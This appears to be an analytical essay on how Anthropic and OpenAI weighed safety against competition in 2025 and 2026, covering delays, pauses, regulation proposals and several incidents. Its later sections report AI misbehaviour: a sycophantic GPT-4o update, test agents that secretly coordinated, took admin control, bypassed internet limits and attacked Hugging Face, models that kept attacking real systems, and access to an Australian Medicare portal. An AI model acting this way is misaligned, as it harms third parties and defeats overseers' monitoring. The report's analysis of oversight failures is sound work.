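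The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the company's executive. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, taste for gambles had practically no relation to Unsafe play. But the two findings aren't directly comparable, because the researchers told the models how to act, while the gambles measured people's own preferences.

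It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. This is little evidence about Claude Opus 5, which didn't take the test, but it is a reason not to assume that every Unsafe choice was strategic. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

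The comparison is still evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that competition alone decides whether players choose Unsafe. Every player faced the same prize and rules, yet the rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17 to 83 per cent. Adding rivals didn't steadily raise or lower the rate either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time in races with three, four and five players respectively, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

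Pham and colleagues also reran the original analysis of the human data and got a coefficient of 0.606 for the rival's last move, compared with the published 0.607. Because they used the same data, this confirms the arithmetic but not that new participants would behave the same way.

### From players to companies

The participants were playing for a few pounds, whereas the head of an AI company could lose the company. The airline studies suggest that managers take safety more seriously when they fear for the firm's survival, so larger stakes might make developers respond more to risk than the players did. Larger stakes also make winning more attractive, however, and it is hard to guess which effect is larger.

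Players also had at most two minutes for each choice, while a developer can spend weeks on a release and employ a safety team to argue for delay. But the players knew their exact risk, which no developer does, and still made much the same choices at 60 per cent risk as at 90. Better risk estimates might therefore change a company's decisions less than one would hope. A company could also copy its rivals more than an individual would, if it uses their progress as its aspiration level.

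The biggest difference is that an Unsafe choice could destroy only that player's own earnings, so self-interest gave players reason to consider the full risk. A developer facing a shared hazard has less reason to hold back. Han and colleagues report that their theoretical results still hold when racers share the setbacks, but the experiment did not include that condition.

Because the risk was private, players could also avoid it by coming second. With a 90 per cent cap, the revised model favours opening Safe and then copying the rival, because this keeps a player half a step behind an Unsafe rival for the rest of the race. That player loses the prize but never faces a setback. Deliberately coming second would not protect a developer if the winner's system caused a disaster.

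## What developers gave up when safety was costly

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI several times risked falling behind competitors by holding back a model or stopping training for safety or security reasons. These decisions should give some idea of how much commercial advantage developers will give up for safety, if they are willing to give up any. There should be hardly any such decisions if competition alone determines what developers do.

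Anthropic's short delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 cost less than the decisions of 2026, and too little to distinguish between the accounts. A developer would accept a delay that costs almost nothing whether it has a risk threshold, puts a price on risk, or has a rival close behind.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities, and chose not to sell it to the general public. It gave about 50 partners access through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The partners found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic also said that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model broadly.

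In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, quotes the remark and complains that he made it months after the fact.

Losing a lead matters in this market, but Anthropic kept some of Mythos's value through its partners' use of the model and the enormous publicity. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic had just passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI start-up, at nearly $1 trillion. Investors were valuing the whole company, including its popular coding product, so the figure is little guide to the value of Mythos itself. It does suggest that Anthropic was doing well enough elsewhere to afford restraint over one model.

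Anthropic's lead also matters for the competition account. The company was several months ahead and gave up some of that lead, as the race models predict a leader that cares about safety would.

In 2026 Anthropic also refused to remove some of its guardrails for the Trump administration, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware. The refusal looks like a fixed limit, though a company that weighed every decision commercially might also have refused if it thought the loss of staff and reputation from giving in would outweigh the value of the government's business.

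### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. On 18 August the company announced that it had taken a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August. OpenAI published these dates in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after ending the hold, so the pauses probably delayed its research more than they reduced its sales.

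Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Two weeks is a noticeable part of that gap, but hardly enough to make a leading developer fall far behind.

OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting the model operate other software. Read literally, the statement covered most of the work that turns a new model into a product.

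How long the pause lasted is less clear. OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by 19 November, when the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed them. A company can hardly test a model for office or programming work without letting it use tools, so OpenAI must have resumed at least some of the paused work within about eight weeks. It may have resumed testing well before training, since GPT-6.2 Astra could be a refinement of a model OpenAI had mostly trained before the pause.

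### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the release had been due in October.

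Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI had therefore spent several weeks selling an older model against newer competitors by the time GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, but it had not fallen far behind. Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability. On another, it scored 62, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2 and 61 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

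OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and had a competitive replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale within about seven weeks. A developer with a fixed safety threshold would do this if the first model failed its safety tests and the second passed. A satisficer would also do this, but might have lowered its standard between the two models as Fable 5.2 took customers. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart if OpenAI published results for both models on the same tests of unauthorised behaviour.

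### Anthropic delays its next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) described several voluntary steps by Anthropic. The one that made headlines was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company says that no accident prompted its decision.

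*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph of the essay that gives the reason for the pause. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve both, especially the protection of its model weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

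Anthropic also barred its researchers from using each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. They may still use it for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents all the voluntary measures as experiments, without making any permanent.

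Other steps required people and equipment. Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which could equally be evidence of diligence or of how much had been wrong.

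Anthropic also paused the general release of some new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had still kept updating its best models, Fable and Mythos, that autumn. The pause mainly delayed what it would sell the following year.

### What six weeks cost

The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), filed on 26 October, shows why releasing a model late is expensive. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints.

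Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week. At that rate of growth, revenue rises by about 19 per cent in six weeks. If the delay pushed the whole growth curve back by six weeks, Anthropic would at any moment earn about 16 per cent less than it otherwise would have. As a rough estimate, that is some $2.7 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level of revenue.

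The true loss could be much smaller, because a company can keep improving and selling its existing models while pretraining is delayed. It could also be larger if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers even during a delay, and Yeni Şafak puts the company's commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 at $417 billion or more.

The delay also seems to have slowed research very little. Using a forecasting model, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project projects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. During the six weeks, researchers can keep improving their methods for the run that starts in January, and the chips can do other work. If Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up less than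 the delay's length suggests, for much the same reason that the delay gave the world little extra time. The delay's value would then lie mostly in the better security and alignment that Anthropic achieved before January.

Lifland expects the 14-day rule to matter more than a six-week delay. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

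The rule affects how Anthropic plans to compete. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a business plan centred on using AI to build better AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if this fails. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic that autumn. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Tech Trenches relates that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic had warned investors that such internal use might advance capabilities faster than it could develop matching safety measures (quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026).

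Staff pay is the easiest cost to count but perhaps the least informative. If each of 100 people cost $2 million a year, an invented but generous figure, the transfer would cost about 0.3 per cent of annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. But the people who lead capabilities teams are worth far more than their pay to a company in a race, and Anthropic can't simply hire a hundred replacements.

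The company could afford all this. Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, which is a great deal of slack in Cyert and March's terms.

Restraint also brings Anthropic some commercial benefit. Amodei says that many of its recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies then become more interested in the practice themselves, an effect he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want a job at a company have a reason to praise its safety practices. Even so, if safety practices help Anthropic recruit researchers, the company recovers part of what it gives up for them.

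### A good day on the stock market

Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days when Amodei published the essay. They rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9 per cent, and closed at $106.45. The rise does not necessarily mean that the delay cost shareholders nothing, or that they welcomed it.

But the delay was already public. Anthropic had written in its October prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights, and newspapers reported it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026), for example, said that the company had delayed a powerful new model over security concerns. Anyone who bought shares in November could have known about the delay, so the share price probably already reflected most of its cost.

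MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. Anthropic's shares were up about 7 per cent in the morning, according to Tech Trenches, and that gain had more than doubled by the close, when the funds would have been buying. OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence the same day, and investors may have thought OpenAI would slow down too, or that new laws would keep out competitors.

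Economists normally estimate the effect of an announcement as the difference between the shares' actual return that day and the return expected given how the market moved. Estimating the expected return requires a long record of how the shares move with the market, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only about a week. In that week the company's value had fallen from a peak of $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, so a 16 per cent move was not unusual.

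The amounts also differ greatly in size. The 15.9 per cent rise added roughly $200 billion to the company's value, so a delay that cost $2.7 billion, or even ten times as much, would not be detectable in it. The shares might have risen further without the delay.

Outside shareholders have limited power over such decisions. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Outside investors therefore can't vote the founders out for being slow, though a falling share price would still hurt because staff own shares and the company will need more money.

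### Did restraint shrink as the stakes grew?

A developer that weighs risk against commercial value stops waiting once delay costs too much, while one with a fixed risk threshold keeps waiting. The fairest test of which approach a company follows would compare two of its decisions that carried the same risk but different commercial stakes.

Anthropic comes closest to providing such a pair. It held Mythos back for about four months in the first half of 2026, and in the autumn it delayed pretraining by six weeks. The second delay was shorter, and by then each week brought in more revenue. Sales were $16.3 billion in the first half and grew by 145 per cent from the first quarter to the second, which implies about $4.7 billion and then $11.6 billion. Third-quarter sales were $16.8 billion.

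The sums at stake changed less than the lengths of the delays. Anthropic's total sales during the four months were between $11 billion and $12 billion, and six weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate come to about $8 billion. These figures are sales, not losses, but a company prepared to risk a roughly fixed amount for safety would shorten its delays in about this way as its sales grew.

That is suggestive but weak evidence of a trend, because two decisions would be too few to establish one even if they were alike. In the first case Anthropic kept a finished model from customers, and in the second it postponed the start of training. The dangers were different, and six weeks is only a minimum. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also held back the general release of other new models in November until it had better means of detecting misuse. That hold could last longer than the one on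 Mythos.

OpenAI's record suggests the opposite. It paused some training for two weeks in August, then announced a broader pause in September and gave up a model, even though Anthropic was releasing strong products at the time. But OpenAI's estimate of the danger must have risen too, since it had just seen its safeguards fail again, and a developer that weighs risk against commercial value will do more to reduce the risk when it thinks the risk is higher.

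The table sets the larger decisions against the four accounts.

| Decision | Ranking or threshold | Price | Good enough | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access to Mythos Preview | Fits: Anthropic judged safeguards too weak for broad release | Fits: limited access kept some of the value | Weak: no accident came first | Partly fits: Anthropic had a lead to spend |
| OpenAI's August pauses | Partly fits: OpenAI wrote new requirements as it went | Fits if OpenAI raised its estimate of the risk | Fits: they followed a break-in | Weak: OpenAI stopped work in a close race |
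| OpenAI's September pause | Partly fits: it depended on safeguards, with no published standard | Fits if OpenAI raised its estimate again | Fits: another failure came first | Weak: it came as Anthropic released a new model |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Fits if its successor passed the same tests | Fits: a replacement was weeks away | Fits: OpenAI rejected one option and took the next | Weak: OpenAI gave up a competitive product |
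| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Partly fits: Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied | Fits: the loss in capability was small | Weak: no accident came first | Partly fits: Anthropic was slightly ahead |

The price account fits every row partly because it is so flexible. It can attribute restraint to a low cost or, when the cost was high, to a greater risk that nobody outside the company can measure. The account in which developers settle for "good enough" is easier to disprove, because it predicts that they react to failures. That prediction fits OpenAI well and Anthropic badly.

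Competition does not fully explain the companies' choices, since both stopped work that their rivals could continue, but it helps explain how much they gave up. Every delay of known length was shorter than the several months by which a leader can be ahead of its rivals, except perhaps the delay over Mythos, when Anthropic had an unusual lead. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

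Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that this is a rational position for someone who trusts his own company more than the others. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if Anthropic leads a fast race and 60 per cent if someone else does. If Anthropic stops and everyone else carries on, that chance falls by 20 points. If a general halt made a good outcome certain, stopping would be worthwhile only if the chance *x* of persuading the others were above 0.5, because 60 + 40*x* must be greater than 80. The weak point is the 20-point difference, since Amodei's rivals may well think the same of their own companies.

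January could be a better test than any of these cases. If a competitor releases a much stronger model before Anthropic finishes its security work, a developer with a fixed safety threshold will extend the delay, while one that weighs risk against commercial value may start training. Outsiders would learn a lot if Anthropic stated now what level of security would satisfy it.

### Decisions that outsiders never see

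A company has good reason to announce a delay and almost none to announce that it considered one and refused. Suppose a developer's safety staff propose ten delays in a year, and its executives accept the three least expensive. The public hears about those three but not about the seven that were rejected as too expensive, so the company appears to always put safety first when in fact it does so only if the cost is fairly low.

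Some restraint also goes unreported. Outsiders know that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays only because its chair testified in court. Companies may keep quiet about a delay to avoid alarming customers or helping rivals. More refusals than delays probably go unreported, since a delay is good publicity for a company that wants a reputation for safety, but outsiders don't have the figures.

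An announced delay may not have delayed anything. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start in January.

The prospectus is the best evidence that the pause was real. A false statement in it could expose Anthropic to legal action, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something. The prospectus also shows that the company had made the decision by 26 October, well before the essay could win it any praise. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thinks an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public promise. That is plausible for a large deception, but less so if the run the company describes as a November one would have started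 in mid-December anyway.

The 14-day rule is harder still to verify. Anthropic decides whether a job counts as capabilities research or safety research, and the two overlap a lot. For example, a better method of finding faults in a model's reasoning can help make the next model more capable. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge these cases, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model.

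### Making every company wait

Gan's labs accept far more delay under a common rule than when racing. Such a rule could therefore make companies much more restrained without changing their values.

Amodei asked for such rules in both of his essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November he proposed a law that would make every frontier developer wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Safety research would be exempt.

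The rule targets a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. If AI help doubles the speed of research every year, a lab that must always use models 75 days older than its best will do research about 13 per cent more slowly than it could. If the speed doubles every three months, the same rule slows research by about 43 per cent. A waiting period therefore slows research most when progress is accelerating fastest, and a regulator doesn't have to forecast when that will be. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period would slow research by about 3 per cent in the slower case and 10 per cent in the faster one.

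Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait. He generously assumes that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. Two months is between a sixth and a third of the lead that Amodei thinks American developers usually have over Chinese ones.

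That lead limits any purely American rule. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development now, try hard to negotiate that agreement, and resume as slowly as possible only if the talks failed. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he expects more from careful work at home.

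Capability thresholds are the other main way to bind all developers. Amodei would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that passes a certain level of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. He suggests no specific levels and would have a qualified agency choose them. OpenAI's essay of the same day asks every frontier developer to commit never to build superintelligence if doing so means losing control of it. Tech Trenches objects that OpenAI named no threshold, timetable or enforcer.

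Under a shared threshold, a company that had to stop would know that its rivals must stop at the same level. But it is difficult to decide whether safety has improved enough, and the Preparedness Framework also leaves this to judgement. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He accepts that disputes over blocking particular models are probably unavoidable given the present science of risk assessment. He would still rather a government had the power to block models than leave the decision to companies that weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

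These rules require inspectors who can see unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host outside evaluators and give them employee-level access. Mowshowitz reports that neither has given them quite that much, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. Limits on evaluators' access would make a waiting period that relied on them less effective.

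### Whom the rules would protect

Some critics think calls for regulation are themselves a commercial move. The blog Tech Trenches argues that a company which has just raised $81 billion can easily cover the cost of government tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, while a newcomer would pay the same with a fraction of the money. If compliance cost $50 million a quarter, for instance, it would take 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and 5 per cent of a rival's revenue of $1 billion. The blog also observes that Anthropic's warnings tend to come close to a product launch or a share sale, although it admits it can't prove anyone timed them.

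The argument is strongest for fixed costs such as testing and paperwork, and weaker for the waiting period, which applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The company with the best model has the most to lose from leaving it unused for three months, and the rule would give competitors time to catch up. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A start-up would face the burden only as it approached the leaders, but that would still be an obstacle to overtaking them.

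A self-interested company can also propose a good rule. If a waiting period lowers the risk of disaster, it does so whether or not Anthropic's shareholders benefit. The motive matters more in the details of the rule, because a company can ask for provisions that hurt others and leave out those that would hurt itself.

The critics have better evidence on this point. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law.

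Amodei's November essay is much stricter. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says complying with it should not protect AI companies from liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points. But no bill yet contains the waiting period, and no one is sponsoring one. The text Anthropic's lobbyists next take to Congress will be better evidence than the essay of how much the company wants the law to restrain it.

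## Trade-offs that nobody decided to make

Executives chose the delays of 2026 and announced them. Other trade-offs between safety and commercial value never reach an executive, because nobody measures the risk or because the person who notices it doesn't tell anyone with the power to act. If this happens often, how much a company values safety will explain only part of what it does.

People may take a dangerous shortcut because they weighed the risk against the gain and accepted it. The shortcut can also result from sequential attention, from standards that have slipped, or from a plain error, in which people meant to take a precaution and failed to. The accident can look the same in every case, so the best evidence of the cause is what people wrote and did beforehand. Most of what outsiders know about the cases of 2025 and 2026, however, comes from accounts the companies wrote afterwards.

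### An update that users liked

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

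Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, with mostly good results. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance.

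OpenAI also had expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the numbers looked good. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

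Somebody did make a decision, but OpenAI describes it as a choice between two kinds of evidence. It doesn't mention weighing possible harm against commercial gain, and it doesn't mention a deadline or competitor. A delay would also have lost OpenAI little, because the old version still worked and OpenAI was using it again within days. Even a developer that gave fairly little weight to safety could have justified another week of testing.

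The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked whether users approved. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of flawed updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. When testers report unease, the chance of a flaw rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A good A/B result doesn't lower that chance if users like flawed updates as much as sound ones.

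A small test is also likely to miss rare harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a model that seriously harmed one user in 10,000 would harm 50,000 people. A test on 5,000 users would have a 61 per cent chance of including none of them. Even if the test did include a harmed user, that user might still have given the model a thumbs-up.

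The best explanation is therefore that OpenAI had not measured whether the model was good for people. It had only impressions of that, so it relied on its data about whether people liked the model. Notes from the launch meeting could change this conclusion. If someone had forecast that a more agreeable model would keep people using ChatGPT for longer, the launch would look more like a deliberate trade-off. If testers had voiced similar unease about earlier updates that turned out well, staff may have learned to discount it, and a gradual lowering of standards would be the better explanation.

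OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let some users opt in to an early trial, and said it would announce even small updates. These are sensible remedies for a missing measurement, but they apply to launches, and the worst failures of 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models.

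### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. An internal research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it gives customers' models because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Many copies of a model worked as agents on separate tasks. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service, and some reached the internet without permission.

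OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw signs of both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted security staff, who traced the activity to a hacking test and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

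On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. This explanation is believable but incomplete. The team that saw the activity in May and the responders who traced it in June both had information the leaders needed. OpenAI has not explained why neither group's information reached them, and said in August that it was still reviewing the process.

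Sequential attention fits the first week of July best. The staff had a broken service, so they repaired it, closed the security holes they had found and restarted the tests within two days. Cyert and March described this kind of search, which stays close to the symptom. The people doing the repairs weren't clearly responsible for the wider question of whether it was safe to keep testing agents that had begun to cooperate. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

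The advice of 27 June is harder to classify. The on-call staff may have considered what stopping would cost and judged the risk worth taking. They may also have grown used to models cheating. According to OpenAI, reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way that nobody intended, is a long-standing problem in all current frontier models. Someone who saw it every week might have seen agents sharing answers as another routine case.

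Their notes from that day would help a lot in explaining the advice. An estimate of the cost of stopping would suggest a deliberate choice, while a mention of earlier harmless cases would suggest that standards were slipping. If the company's instructions already required staff to stop such a test, the advice was simply a mistake.

OpenAI also lacked a measurement it could have made. After the incident, it searched its training records and found that forbidden communication between agents had risen sharply during one training run. It had improved its monitors using what it learned from the break-in, so the same search in June might have found less. But OpenAI also tested the automatic reviewer already used in its products on some of the agents' activity, and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had a good reason to test its models without the usual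 restraints, but not to stop monitoring them.

For a week after the attack, nobody at OpenAI realised what had happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Another internal alert followed on 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This sequence is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not knowingly conceal the attack.

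OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the incident, but only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They could study in detail how some 1,200 agents communicated and why about 700 of them joined the attack. The sighting in May, the advice in June and the repairs of 5 and 6 July all came earlier, so OpenAI's own account is the main source for the human decisions that mattered most.

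OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which warnings staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. This suggests that in June it was unclear who had to decide. The rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission doesn't help in such a case, because no director hears about the choice until it is too late.

### A connection that nobody checked

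OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

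Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, as Axios also reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by checking the connection beforehand, watching the tests live, or reading more of the records.

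Occasional spot checks would probably have failed. A random sample of 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have had to read about 11 per cent, or some 15,000 runs, for an even chance of finding one. But testing the connection before the first run could have revealed the fault without anyone reading the records.

The open internet connection looks like a plain error, since neither company gained anything from it. It is harder to say why the error lasted about three months. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked, and their contract and emails could show whether either had promised to. Anthropic had also been running hacking tests since February 2025, so a long period without apparent problems may have made checks seem unnecessary. If a manager had refused an engineer's request for live monitoring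 because of the cost, the lack of monitoring would be a deliberate trade-off, even though the open connection was not.

The timing of the review supports the view that organisations respond to failures more than to estimates of risk. Anthropic could have searched its older records in May or June, and once it started, it found all three incidents by the following day. The main change in July was a competitor's public embarrassment. Anthropic's later delay in pretraining, its largest announced decision, followed no accident, so it fits this view less well than the company's handling of its tests.

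Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for a company that sells the models, and it is only partly right. The models had false information about where they were, but Opus 4.7 kept attacking one organisation's systems after recognising that they were real. Anthropic admits this, and that another model, Mythos 5, fell short of ideal behaviour. It said it was discussing an independent review with METR that would include all the transcripts. Such a review would be a better basis for judging the models than Anthropic's own summary.

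### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records. The company learned of the access in August, while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face incident. It e-mailed the government on 10 September at a publicly listed address, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach later that month. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

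The table separates the time each company took to find out from the time it took to tell those affected.

| Incident | Access | Company found out | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (still trying to reach one on 30 July) |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September |

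In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to discover the access, then waited between 10 and 40 days to report it. Poor monitoring explains the delay in discovery but not the delay in reporting, because by then somebody at OpenAI already knew about the access.

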